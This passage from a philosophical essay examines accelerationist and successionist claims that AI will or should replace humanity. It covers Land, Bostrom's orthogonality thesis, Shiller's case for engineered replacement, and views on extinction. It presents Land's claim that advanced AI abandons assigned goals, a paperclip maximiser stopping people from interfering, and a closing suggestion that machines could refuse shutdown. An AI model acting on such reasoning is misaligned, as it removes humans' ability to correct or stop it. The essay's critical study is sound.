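Teilhard argues that a goal that exists only in the future could not hold this process together, because people cannot love something that does not yet exist. He concludes that Omega must already exist outside the process and attract it, and he identifies Omega with Christ. He also says that humanity is certain to reach its goal, and he ends the book by comparing human history to the Way of the Cross, the path Jesus walked to his execution, carrying his cross.

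In a savage 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar ridiculed Teilhard's claim in the preface that his book was purely scientific. Medawar had a point, since fossils can show that brains grew in some lineages but not that all minds will one day converge. But Teilhard does say that God guarantees this convergence, so readers who don't believe in God know which part of his argument to reject.

The physicist Frank Tipler tried to keep the Omega Point and replace Teilhard's guarantee with a physical one. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he argued that the universe would eventually collapse, and that computers could use the energy of the collapse to run without limit and bring back, as simulations, everyone who had ever lived. Four years later astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely. Unlike Teilhard's guarantee, Tipler's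 could be contradicted by observation.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on where progress came from

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern beliefs about progress are the Christian story of salvation in secular form. His publisher describes modern interpretations of history as "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result".

Löwith gave a short version of the argument in the paper *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*. The ancient Greeks, he says, expected future events to follow the same pattern as past ones. The historian Polybius described Rome's rise to world power but thought that states grow and decay in a cycle. Polybius admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would fall too. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians instead looked forward to a fulfilment and interpreted the past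 as preparation for it, which Löwith calls "a prophecy in reverse".

The French bishop Bossuet wrote the last theology of history on this plan in 1681. In 1756 Voltaire took up the story where Bossuet had stopped, with Charlemagne, and replaced God's will with human reason and providence with progress. But according to Löwith, Voltaire still depended on the Christian expectation of a future fulfilment. Events do not display a common purpose, so people can see history as one meaningful movement only if they presuppose a goal. Kurzweil's six epochs fit this description well, because without the last one, in which the universe wakes up, they would be a series of events with no goal.

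Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that Löwith had found a similarity between Christian and modern ideas and assumed that the modern ones came from the Christian ones. To prove this, Löwith would have to identify a particular idea, show that it was originally Christian, and show that modern thinkers took it over. Providence does not meet the second requirement, because Christians took the idea from the Stoics.

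Blumenberg also thought the idea of progress was too different from the Christian idea of the end of history to have come from it. The Last Judgment breaks into history from outside, while progress extends what people are already doing. Besides, by the time anyone believed in progress, Christians mostly dreaded the end of the world, and the early church had already prayed for God to postpone it.

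He finds one source of the idea of progress in astronomy. Astronomers can measure very slow movements in the sky more exactly by comparing observations made centuries apart, so no single astronomer can complete the work, and later ones know more because they come later. Seventeenth-century writers who doubted that ancient literature was unbeatable arrived at a similar idea. These were modest claims about particular subjects. But theology had also taught Europeans to ask what the whole of history was for, and the question remained after many of them stopped believing theology's answer. The idea of progress became the new answer, though nobody had developed it for such a large question.

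Blumenberg's distinction works well for AI. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are progress in his modest sense, but no measurement of them can support the claim that the universe was bound to produce machine minds, which is an answer to the old question about the whole of history. Löwith and Blumenberg also disagree less than they seem to, since both think that question came from Christianity.

They would probably have disagreed about acceleration. The historian Reinhart Koselleck traced the idea of acceleration to the Christian belief that God would shorten the last days. In 1532 Martin Luther objected when his colleague Melanchthon said the world might last another four hundred years. Blumenberg answered that shortening the time before the end is different from fitting more into the time there is. He thought people want research to go faster because it takes longer than a lifetime. Both motives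 appear among accelerationists. Andreessen has the one Blumenberg describes, since he counts the people who will die if a medicine is late. Land is much closer to Luther, because his thresholds come faster and faster as a final date approaches.

### Hegel's cunning of reason

G. W. F. Hegel was open about the role of providence in his philosophy. In his lectures on history in the 1820s, he called the subject a theodicy, a justification of God in view of the evil in the world. He described history as a slaughter-bench for the happiness of peoples and asked what the sacrifices were for. He answered that people were becoming conscious of their freedom. In his account, reason brings this about through its "cunning", by using the passions of individuals, who suffer for it. Julius Caesar, for example, wanted power for himself, but in pursuing it he did what Rome's history required.

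Capitalism in Land's account works much like Hegel's cunning of reason, since a tycoon who chases another ten billion dollars is serving a larger machine. Marx also thought that owners seeking profit were unintentionally preparing the workers' emancipation. But in Hegel and Marx, people become freer through this process, while Land's account includes no such gain in freedom.

Hegel applied the scheme only to the past. He wrote that the owl of Minerva begins its flight at dusk, meaning that philosophers understand an age only when it is nearly over. Accelerationists who apply the scheme to the future give up this safeguard, because they claim to know what present losses are for before anyone has seen the result. Negarestani takes a different idea from Hegel, that minds develop by criticising their own earlier forms, a process that can continue without a final stage.

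Immanuel Kant noticed a moral difficulty with final stages in a 1784 essay, where he found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last would have the luck to live in. In many successionist stories, even the builders' descendants won't live in it. Blumenberg adds that if history had a final goal, those who claimed to know it could treat everyone else as a means to it. If progress is endless, nobody has that excuse, because there is no final generation for whose sake the others worked.

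### Popper on predicting history

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, did not rest his case on where such ideas came from. He argued that nobody could know them to be true. He used the word "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course, and in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", as naimisha_forest quotes him in *Can we predict the future course of history?* The argument is short:

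1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Anyone who could say today what physicists will discover next year would already have discovered it. Popper thought the same limit applied to a calculating machine trying to predict its own results, so it would apply to a superintelligence too.

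Popper accepted social predictions that depend on conditions, such as an economist's forecast that rents will rise if a city grows and nobody builds. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, too, only pointed to tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. Popper answered that a trend is not a law. A population may grow for centuries and then stop growing within a decade if conditions change, so anyone who relies on a trend has to say what keeps it going.

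He also denied that anyone could find a law of history by watching history, because there is only one history to watch. In the passage that Farnam Street quotes, he says that observing a single caterpillar, however carefully, would not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly. We know that caterpillars become butterflies because we have seen many do so, but we have never seen another humanity develop, so we can't learn in the same way what ours might be a stage toward.

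Sutton's prediction that researchers will work out how intelligence works seems to be exactly what Popper forbids. Sutton could reply that he predicts only that they will find the answer, not what it will be. That prediction is easier to make, but it can still be wrong. In September 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert declared in Königsberg that every mathematical problem could be solved. The day before, in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced a result showing that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Sutton's prediction is safer than Hilbert's, since brains prove that intelligence is possible. But researchers may also learn how to keep intelligent machines obedient, and then succession would not follow. Sutton can't exclude this without knowing what they will discover.

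Popper's argument also counts against the promise of a *superior* intelligence after the singularity. If human prediction by definition fails at that point, nobody can know that what comes next will be better.

### Midgley, Gray and Noys

In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), the British philosopher Mary Midgley says that people need a picture of the world that gives their lives meaning. She objects to scientists who pass off a bad one as science, not to religion itself. She noticed that popular books on evolution often end with prophecies that the earlier chapters give no evidence for. In one of them, the biochemist William Day expected a new species, "Omega man", to emerge, perhaps with mechanical help, and to pass into new dimensions of space and time.

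Midgley called the mistake behind such prophecies the escalator fallacy, the belief that evolution is a moving staircase with humans near the top and something better above them. She traced it to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and Herbert Spencer rather than Darwin, whose theory is more like a bush that grows in every direction. Sutton's sequence from dust to designed machines is an escalator in her sense. Besides comparing evolution with religion, her argument identifies a specific error, predicting further ascent when nothing in the theory supports it. It has less force against Faggella, whose case does not depend on evolution leading upward.

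John Gray, another British philosopher, is more pessimistic. In *Straw Dogs* (2002) he argues that scientific knowledge accumulates but human beings stay much the same, so they can lose whatever they gain in ethics and politics. His example is often torture, which liberal states had condemned and American officials revived after 2001. He sees faith in human progress as the Christian hope of salvation without God. He also argues that "humanity" cannot take charge of anything, because there are only particular people with conflicting needs.

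That last point counts against left accelerationists, who want people to master technology collectively, at least as much as against successionists, who like to say that humanity is giving birth to its heir. But the loss of some moral gains doesn't show that none last, and people can sign a treaty without sharing a single purpose. Gray rejects providence but is evidently still a fatalist, since he calls technology an event that has befallen the world, a description close to Land's view.

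Benjamin Noys, who gave accelerationism its name, developed his criticism in *Malign Velocities* (2014). Accelerationists hold that "the only way out of capitalism is to take it further", in the words Lyddon quotes, and Noys objects that this idea turns into "the worse, the better". When capitalism exhausts people or throws them out of work, the accelerationist takes their suffering as a sign that the exit from capitalism is near, so no amount of suffering could count as a reason to turn back. Noys also thinks accelerationists turn the experience of serving a machine into a thrill, and he wants political struggles that "do not offer false consolation".

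The charge is fair to Land, who wrote in 2013 that anti-capitalists had held capitalism back and so suppressed its "eschatological implication". It is less fair to Williams and Srnicek, who object to the suffering and want to change direction. Lyddon, who writes as a theologian, makes Noys's point without his hostility. She observes that by keeping ethics out of philosophy, Land moves closer to the Christianity he despises, in which suffering is a necessary part of the history of salvation.

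### Two chief executives on the future

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looks for similar habits among people who build AI. Barkett examines two essays for general readers from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about 10,000 words). The study uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading that connects an author's choice of words with the author's institutional position. Barkett reads each essay separately, then looks for what they share despite their different styles.

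According to Barkett, both men do the following:

- They disclaim the role of prophet and then prophesy. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then imagines doubled lifespans and a lasting victory for democracy.
- They present advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman's Intelligence Age follows the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
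- They admit that there are risks, but the admission does not change the forecast.
- They describe a future that nobody could reach without companies like theirs, and leave out those companies' commercial interests.

Barkett argues that the pattern must come partly from the position the companies occupy, because rivals with different cultures would not converge in this way if it came only from their leaders' personalities. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also explain some of it.

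Barkett's analysis is strongest on Altman's statement that "deep learning worked". As Barkett points out, the statement presents years of disputed decisions and enormous investments as a plain fact, as if nobody had chosen anything. The analysis is weaker where the essays leave room for choice. Altman says that "human will" helps pave the path to the new age, and Amodei says only that humanity was heading for democracy "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett tends to treat such qualifications as part of the technique, which makes the interpretation hard to refute.

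Two essays are also a small sample. Barkett concedes that the study has no comparable company for contrast and no evidence of how readers responded. But it does show that essays promising to benefit human beings, not replace them, can take the form of sacred history. Both companies later held back some of their training, which supports Barkett's insistence that the choices are still open.

### Four tests for hidden providence

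A comparison with religion is more useful if it can come out either way. These questions can be put to any account of where technology is going:

1. Does the end explain the steps? In a providential history, earlier events happen for the sake of later ones.
2. Does the author count setbacks only as delays? People call a bus late because there is a timetable.
3. Does the author rank stages by how close they are to the end?
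4. Does the author call the end good because it is coming?

Teilhard answers yes to the first three questions. He doesn't need to answer yes to the fourth, because he thinks Omega's divinity makes it good, whether or not anyone is about to reach it. Only an author who no longer has that reason is tempted to call the end good because it is arriving. For Lyotard's fable, in which complexity grows by chance and for no purpose, the answer to all four questions is no.

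The table gives the results for one text by each of four authors. They involve judgement, and another reader might change a "partly".

| | End explains steps | Setbacks only delays | Ranked by closeness | Good because coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, "Meltdown" | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdon and his co-author, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sutton, interview with Patel | No | Yes | Partly | No |
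| Negarestani, *The Labor of the Inhuman* | No | No | Partly | No |

Land describes a feedback loop between trade and technology that can drive change without an endpoint, but his series of dates, in which each interval is half the one before, depends on one. He does not call this endpoint good, but he treats politics, and whatever is still human about capital, as merely behind schedule.

Verdon and his co-author rely on a tendency to use up free energy, and this tendency has no final state. They allow that a civilisation can become too uniform to adapt, so some setbacks are real failures, though they think the universe still favours growth elsewhere. They rank civilisations by size and intelligence, not by how close they are to an endpoint. Their answer to the last question is the clearest yes in the table, because they give the "will of the universe" as their reason for telling people to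 speed things up.

Sutton makes a causal argument that people disagree too much to stop the research, so any pause would only postpone it. He places designed machines at the latest stage of the universe's history, but he has a separate reason for admiring them, and he told Patel that succession might turn out badly. His abstract for *The future of AI* would score worse on the last question.

For Negarestani, the steps serve no final goal, since each revision may overturn what people expected of the next. He warns that refusing to adapt to reason leads to cataclysm, which would be a failure rather than a delay. He thinks a change is good only if people can justify it to one another. But he also says that intelligence ought to keep enhancing itself, which poses a difficulty because stages can then be ranked by how enhanced intelligence is, even without a final goal.

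### Which replies succeed

An accelerationist can answer that a belief's resemblance to religion doesn't show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but the evidence later supported it. Gordon (2019), in *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, asks what tracing a belief to religious origins can and cannot accomplish. It can explain why the belief feels obvious to people who have never examined it, which is a good reason to examine it, but it cannot show that the belief is false. The accelerationist's reply therefore defeats critics who rely only on resemblance or descent, including anyone who uses Löwith's thesis as a refutation. It doesn't affect Midgley's point about the escalator or Popper's argument,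 which would apply even to a prophecy with no religious ancestry.

Land's defenders can add that his story contains no salvation for humans. Lê's interpretation suggests this reply, since he thinks Land wanted to deprive people of flattering beliefs about their future. The reply answers the charge that Land promises humanity a happy ending, but a sacred history doesn't have to end happily for the believer. Samuel Hopkins, an eighteenth-century minister in New England, taught that a true Christian should be willing to be damned if God's glory required it. A reader of Land can take a similar satisfaction in siding with what is going to win. The reply also doesn't address the charge that Land treats the outcome as guaranteed, and Lyddon quotes him attributing his pessimism to "iron historical law". She also quotes him in 2023 on minds beyond our horizon, where he adds that "Eternity throbs with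 angels".

The best reply is that forecasting an outcome from a mechanism differs from prophesying it. Astronomers predict that the Sun will make the Earth too hot for oceans without treating the heat as anyone's destiny. Cunningham and colleagues state the threshold at which AI research would sustain its own acceleration, and Pueyo says which political and technical obstacles his scenario leaves out. Such forecasts also meet Popper's standard, because they depend on conditions that other people can check.

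Sutton can use this reply to defend his claim that succession is likely, since he names causes that might bring it about. He can't use it to defend his claim that succession is inevitable unless he shows that no discovery or agreement could interrupt those causes. Land's argument from the feedback between trade and technology has the same limit. Verdon's advice to speed things up isn't a forecast, so he can't use the reply to defend it.

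## Whether a more intelligent successor would be a better one

Even if the forecasts are right and intelligent machines one day replace humanity, people could still ask whether they should welcome it. A successor could think faster and survive longer than humans without being better in any way that gives people a reason to make room for it.

### "Is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality usually begin with what is the case and then move without warning to what people ought to do. He wanted them to explain how the second kind of statement follows from the first. Someone who argues that people ought to help machines because machines will outcompete them needs to give the same explanation. They could add the premise that people ought to help whatever is going to win, but few people would accept that premise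 if it were stated explicitly. It implies, for example, that people had a reason to join the German side in June 1940, when Germany looked likely to win the war.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought evolution could supply a moral standard. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he wrote that the conduct people call good is the more evolved conduct. G. E. Moore objected in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that Spencer had confused "good" with "more evolved". If the two meant the same thing, asking whether more evolved conduct is good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But people do ask, and they disagree about the answer. Moore added that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of whatever is fittest to survive.

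Moore's test proves less than he thought. People could sensibly ask whether water is H₂O before chemists found that it is, so philosophers might discover that goodness is the same thing as some natural property. But evolutionary success is a poor candidate. In 1893 T. H. Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather, pointed out that if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest organisms left might be lichens and microscopic algae. Spencer himself often called conduct good if it brings more pleasure than pain. That is a much better standard, but to meet it a successor would have to be happier than humans or make others happier, and being more evolved would not guarantee either.

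### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a more intelligent mind need not have better goals. Many people expect a mind that is wiser about physics to be wiser about ethics too, which might make intelligence a better guide to goodness than evolutionary success. But according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a chess program that searches for the strongest move could, with one change of sign, search for the weakest just as well. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand perfectly why people value their lives, and use that understanding to stop them from getting in its way.

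*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from the claim that a brilliant mind with bad goals is possible to the claim that intelligence and motives have almost no connection. The first claim shows that a more intelligent successor need not be a better one, but not how likely a bad one is. Bostrom also warns that his orthogonality thesis does not mean it is easy to give a machine whatever goal its makers choose. *General purpose intelligence* has a similarly limited aim, which is to get people who assume that a very intelligent AI "would figure out the right morality" to argue for that assumption.

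Accelerationists could argue that there are moral truths, and that a superintelligence would discover them as it discovers theorems. But knowing a truth is different from caring about it. A successful con man understands that his victims will suffer, and this understanding helps him choose them. Some philosophers reply that nobody fully grasps that an act is wrong without being at least slightly moved to avoid it. If they are right, an uncaring machine would not fully grasp that an act is wrong, but it could still be better than us at physics and war.

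*Advanced Machine Intelligence* (2021), a philosophy dissertation, connects Bostrom's thesis with Hume's point about "is" and "ought". The thesis is closer to Hume's claim that reason is "the slave of the passions", meaning that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but reason cannot by itself make them want anything. Someone could agree with Hume about "ought" and still think, as Land does, that all sufficiently intelligent beings will end up wanting the same thing.

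### Land's will-to-think

Land attacked the orthogonality thesis in posts on his blog, Xenosystems. Taylor (2024), in *Book review*, quotes and assesses them. Land's argument, as she presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a machine's final goal is, it has reasons to protect itself, gather resources and make itself more intelligent.
2. These are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". In other words, every end is an overgrown means.
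3. An advanced intelligence examines its goals as well as its methods, so it will not stay loyal to an arbitrary goal that somebody gave it.
4. A machine that pursues intelligence for its own sake will defeat one that restricts its own thinking.
5. Advanced intelligence will therefore have more intelligence as its final goal.

Bostrom accepts the first premise, but valuing something as a means is different from valuing it as a final end. A couple saving for a house want as much money as they can get, but they spend it when they find the right one. A paperclip maximiser would likewise make itself more intelligent only as long as that promised more paperclips, and would then turn to making them. An observer watching it improve itself could not tell whether its final end was intelligence or paperclips until it had to choose between them.

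Human beings provide some evidence that means become ends. Natural selection favoured love for one's children because parents who felt it left more descendants, and people now love adopted children who carry none of their genes. But people also came to love music, gossip and football, and very few of them care about intelligence above everything else. If selection for reproduction can produce creatures who want so many other things, that supports Bostrom more than Land.

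The third premise leaves out the standard by which a machine would judge its goals. At first, the machine could judge them only by the standards it already holds. A paperclip maximiser that considered giving up paperclips would notice that this would lead to fewer paperclips. Writers on AI make the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he is now opposed to killing. Land proposes a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks that refusing it would mean trusting something above intelligence as a guide to doing right. But Gandhi could refuse this pill without rejecting greater intelligence. He could look for a slower way to become more intelligent and check after each step whether he still opposed violence.

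Taylor says she would be inclined to take Land's pill. She thinks he refutes a cruder view that human values are already complete and thinking only serves them. A rabbit has no preference about how to arrange the stars. People would have to think a great deal to form a sensible one, and that thinking would probably change their values. But she does not think he has shown that a paperclip maximiser is impossible.

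She also suggests that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would do the same things for millions of years. Both would turn most of the Earth into computers and collect more of the Sun's energy, and they would differ only over what to do with the results. This is hard to believe, because an AI that cared about the people living on Earth would have an excellent reason to leave the planet alone and start somewhere else.

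Land's argument from competition, "Who's going to win?", is no more decisive. As long as it has rivals, a paperclip maximiser can pursue intelligence as hard as any other machine, so competition need not favour a machine that values intelligence for its own sake. Even if such a machine won, calling it better because it won would repeat the mistake Moore found in Spencer.

Land finally argues that anyone who thinks about whether to trust thinking has already decided to trust it, so "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself". But we can rely on something without valuing it above everything else. A woman who relies completely on a map to find her mother's house would still burn it to keep her mother warm. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Negarestani returns to his quarrel with Land and refuses to be polite, because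 he considers politeness toward a position that "immunizes itself against reasons" a kind of complicity. The complaint fits Land's argument well, because Land treats every objection as a refusal to think and so never has to consider whether one of them is right.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller makes a better case for a successor because he starts from well-being instead of intelligence. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in 2017, argues as follows:

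1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the capacities for joy, love and philosophical insight.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and ageing.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
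4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than humans do.
5. People should therefore engineer the extinction of humanity and leave the resources to artificial creatures.

The words "even if this changes who will exist" address a puzzle that Parfit made famous. A large policy, such as burning more coal, affects where people work and whom they marry, so after a century or two it changes which individuals exist. Those individuals can't complain that the policy left them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that anyone who agrees should also accept his third premise, since both judgments favour a future population with more well-being over a different one with less.

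The philosopher Jan Narveson resisted this kind of reasoning, saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On his view, nobody is deprived if happy machines never exist. But this view also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate, so Shiller's third premise is harder to reject than it looks.

The second premise is weaker. Shiller expects designers to choose their creations' character, but engineers today cannot choose all the motives that AI systems develop in training. If Roden is right that nobody can judge posthumans before they exist, people could not know whether they had left the cruelty out until it was too late.

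Shiller replies to several other objections. If struggle and imperfection make life meaningful, he says, designers could build the right amount into artificial creatures, and it would be surprising if humans already had it. To the suggestion that technology could improve people instead of replacing them, he replies that human bodies are hard to repair and need a lot of food and space. If humans add to the world's diversity, he argues, artificial creatures could add more, and a token number of people could live on in small communities.

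He also respects the claims of people who already exist. He rules out force and suicide, and says he would not bar anyone from having children. He expects humanity to disappear as each generation makes artificial children or is smaller than the last. He says that doing this would be "the good and decent thing", but not that people have a duty to do it.

These limits make extinction very unlikely. If a community of 10,000 people declined to take part and grew by 1 per cent a year, it would number about 210 million after a thousand years. So the plan requires either unanimous agreement, which people will never reach, or pressure on those who refuse. Shiller could settle for a world in which artificial creatures have most of the resources and humans the rest, but that is coexistence, and somebody would have to protect the humans' share.

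People now alive may also lose more than he thinks. Many of them want their families, languages and religions to continue, and would feel that something had gone badly wrong if these were about to end. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* partly addresses this concern. It argues that human-like lives that continue after our deaths help give our own lives meaning, and that artificial offspring could provide them. But people could create artificial offspring and still have human children.

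Shiller calls doubt about machine minds "a very reasonable stance", especially the doubt that anyone could ever know that a machine was conscious. This doubt matters a great deal to his argument. Suppose conscious machines would get ten times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. Someone who simply maximised expected well-being would then replace humanity as soon as the chance that the machines were conscious rose above one in ten. If the chance were one in five, replacing humanity would double expected well-being, but there would be an 80 per cent chance of a planet on which nobody felt anything. Most people would refuse this bet, and with good reason, because by waiting they lose only some time and may learn more, while nobody would be left to notice if the replacement were a mistake.

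Shiller's principle also applies to the successors. If they learned to build creatures with still better lives, they should make way for them, and no population would ever be entitled to regard the world as its home. He admits that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

### Humans are to AI as apes are to humans

People who write about superintelligence often say that humans will be to AI as apes are to humans. People draw at least three incompatible conclusions from this comparison.

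Some use it to support replacement, much as Verdon and his colleague appealed to the evolutionary forks that produced us. The biologist Michael Levin wants people to "get over the concern with being edged out", as quoted in *Modern Proponents of Anti-Humanity Thought* by Extinction Bounties, a campaign site that opposes him. If highly intelligent and creative agents supplant humanity, he asks, "what better outcome could I hope for?" One better outcome would be for humanity to live alongside them. Gorillas, if they could give an opinion, might also disagree with Levin about being supplanted, and Neanderthals might have too.

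Others see a warning in how humans treat less intelligent animals. Every species of great ape except ours is endangered, mainly because people hunt them and clear their forests, and hardly any of those people hate apes. Humans also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. If machines treated us the same way, we should be frightened. Whether they would depends on their motives, which we can't infer from their intelligence alone if the orthogonality thesis is true.

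The comparison can also be used to argue against measuring worth by intelligence. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have no right to clear a city for a data centre has to explain why people may clear a forest full of chimpanzees. She could appeal to Negarestani's threshold, the ability to answer to reasons, which a reasoning machine would share with us and apes lack. But she would then have given up the idea that the more intelligent being always comes first.

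### Singer on speciesism

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the argument against speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He notes that people differ in intelligence and strength. Nobody thinks a brilliant woman's toothache matters more than a dull man's, so equality cannot depend on equal abilities and must mean giving equal weight to equal interests. An animal that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and ignoring that interest because of the animal's species is like ignoring someone's pain because of his race. Jeremy Bentham had made the main point in 1789, when he wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

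Page was half right when he called Musk a speciesist, because if digital minds had interests, it would be wrong to dismiss those interests just because the minds were digital. But Singer's principle also forbids digital minds to dismiss human interests, and it does not entitle more intelligent beings to displace anyone. Singer asks how greater intelligence could entitle humans to exploit animals if it does not entitle one human to exploit another. By the same reasoning, it would not entitle machines to exploit humans.

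Singer's argument rules out replacing humans on grounds of intelligence, but it does not refute Shiller's argument from well-being. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more happiness from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. Someone who gives equal weight to equal interests, and then maximises the total, would have to give other people's resources to the monster, and a superintelligence capable of immense pleasure could be such a monster.

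### Williams and the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for our own species in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, three years after his death. In his view, nothing matters to the universe, because it has no point of view, and our values are human values even when we apply them to animals. He also denied that concern for humans resembles racism. A racist asked why colour matters usually invents a further reason, such as that the other group is stupid or dangerous, whereas "she's a human being" is by itself a reason to pull someone out of a river.

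Williams imagines that wise, benevolent aliens arrive on Earth and conclude that the world would be better without us. Perhaps they could prove this to people who had freed themselves from every human bias. Williams thinks the right question for anyone who would help the aliens is "Which side are you on?"

He explains well why people need not argue for their own removal, but his explanation has two weaknesses. Plenty of racists have said openly that they side with their own race and need no other reason, so a loyalty is not innocent just because people offer no further reason for it. Loyalty also doesn't seem to depend on species. Suppose a woman learns after twenty years of marriage that her husband comes from another planet and is unrelated to any living thing on Earth. She has as much reason as before to save him from drowning. She cares about the man and their life together, and people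 might one day share their lives with machines.

The best answer to Williams is to keep his conclusion but drop his appeal to species. A healthy man whose organs could save five patients is entitled to keep them without having to show that he is worth more than the five. Humanity may likewise refuse to make way for a superior intelligence, without prejudice or any claim to be superior. But machines that had lives of their own could refuse, on the same grounds, to let people switch them off.

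### What "superhuman" leaves out

At a machine-learning conference in September 2023, the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio why people call AI "superhuman". Vallor recalls in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that she wanted to know how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She worries that the word "superhuman" hides the things about being human that people care about most, though she does not dispute that AI is dangerous or that governments need to control it.

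Vallor is right about the word "superhuman". A crane is much stronger than a person, but nobody calls it a superhuman. A superintelligence, as Pueyo and Bostrom describe it, exceeds people only in what it can do, so anyone who calls it superior without saying at what is treating greater ability as greater worth. A nurse who sits up with a dying stranger is doing something valuable that no test of problem-solving would measure.

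Her argument also depends on the factual claim that an AI tool is "dark inside", meaning it has no experience. She cannot know this of every future machine. If one did have empathy and self-reflection, she would need another reason to withhold the word. Faggella could accept nearly everything she says, since he wants a successor that has more than intelligence.

### Going extinct and being extinct

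In a 2025 article on whether it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone, Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as dying differs from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would be a further loss.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, a more intelligent successor would not be a better one. These views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the way it happens, so if everyone freely decided to have no children, nothing bad would have occurred. Torres holds a qualified version of this view. Parfit disagreed. He thought the difference between a war that kills everyone and a war that kills 99 per cent of people was much greater than the difference between the smaller war and peace, because only the larger war destroys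 the whole future. Carl Sagan once estimated that future at 500 trillion people, assuming that the population stayed the same for ten million years and each person lived for a hundred years. Others think it would be better if there were nobody. David Benatar, for instance, holds that coming into existence is always a harm.

These views differ on whether succession would be good, depending on how it happens and what the machines are like. Some of the conclusions below are inferences, because not all supporters of these views have discussed such cases.

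| | Unfeeling machines kill everyone | People freely have no more children, and happy machines carry on | People freely have no more children, and unfeeling machines carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the process matters (Torres) | Terrible | Not bad | Not bad |
| Any lost happiness matters | Terrible, mostly because of the lost future | No loss, and perhaps a gain | A very great loss |
| The loss of human life and culture matters | Terrible | A loss, unless the machines keep much of it | A very great loss |
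| Existence is a harm (Benatar) | A terrible route to a better state | The harm passes to the machines | Good |

A published reply to Torres agrees that human extinction is relevant but contends that the argument needs correcting at several points. One difficulty is that an equivalence view seems to overlook losses that involve no suffering. If the last string quartet retired and nobody ever played Beethoven again, many people would call this a loss even if no musician suffered, and the end of humanity would be a far greater one. Torres admits some sympathy for this thought. Torres also argues that the process of going extinct could be worse than an ordinary catastrophe, because people who knew that everyone was dying could not take comfort in knowing that life would go on.

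All four views condemn a takeover by force. The dispute about being extinct decides something only when people leave willingly, as in Shiller's proposal.

### Facts about consciousness, and values

If a perfectly reliable test for consciousness and happiness showed that advanced machines felt nothing, Shiller and Faggella would stop wanting those machines to succeed us. Verdon, who assumed without much argument that unconscious machines would lose out, would have to choose between spreading consciousness and capturing energy. Their disagreement with Vallor is largely about facts, and such a test could do much to settle it.

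If the test showed instead that the machines were conscious and far happier than people, Singer's principle would require us to count their interests, and Vallor would lose one of her objections. Narveson would still see no reason to create more of them, and Williams would still ask whose side we were on. Shiller would be ready to start replacing people with them. These philosophers would agree on the facts but disagree about whether happiness matters wherever it occurs and whether people may favour their own kind. Neither result would change Land's view, since he never required a successor to be conscious.

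Even the importance of consciousness is open to dispute. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. Someone who agrees could see some value in a civilisation of unfeeling machines if what they built was beautiful enough, though most people would see none because no one would be there to experience it.
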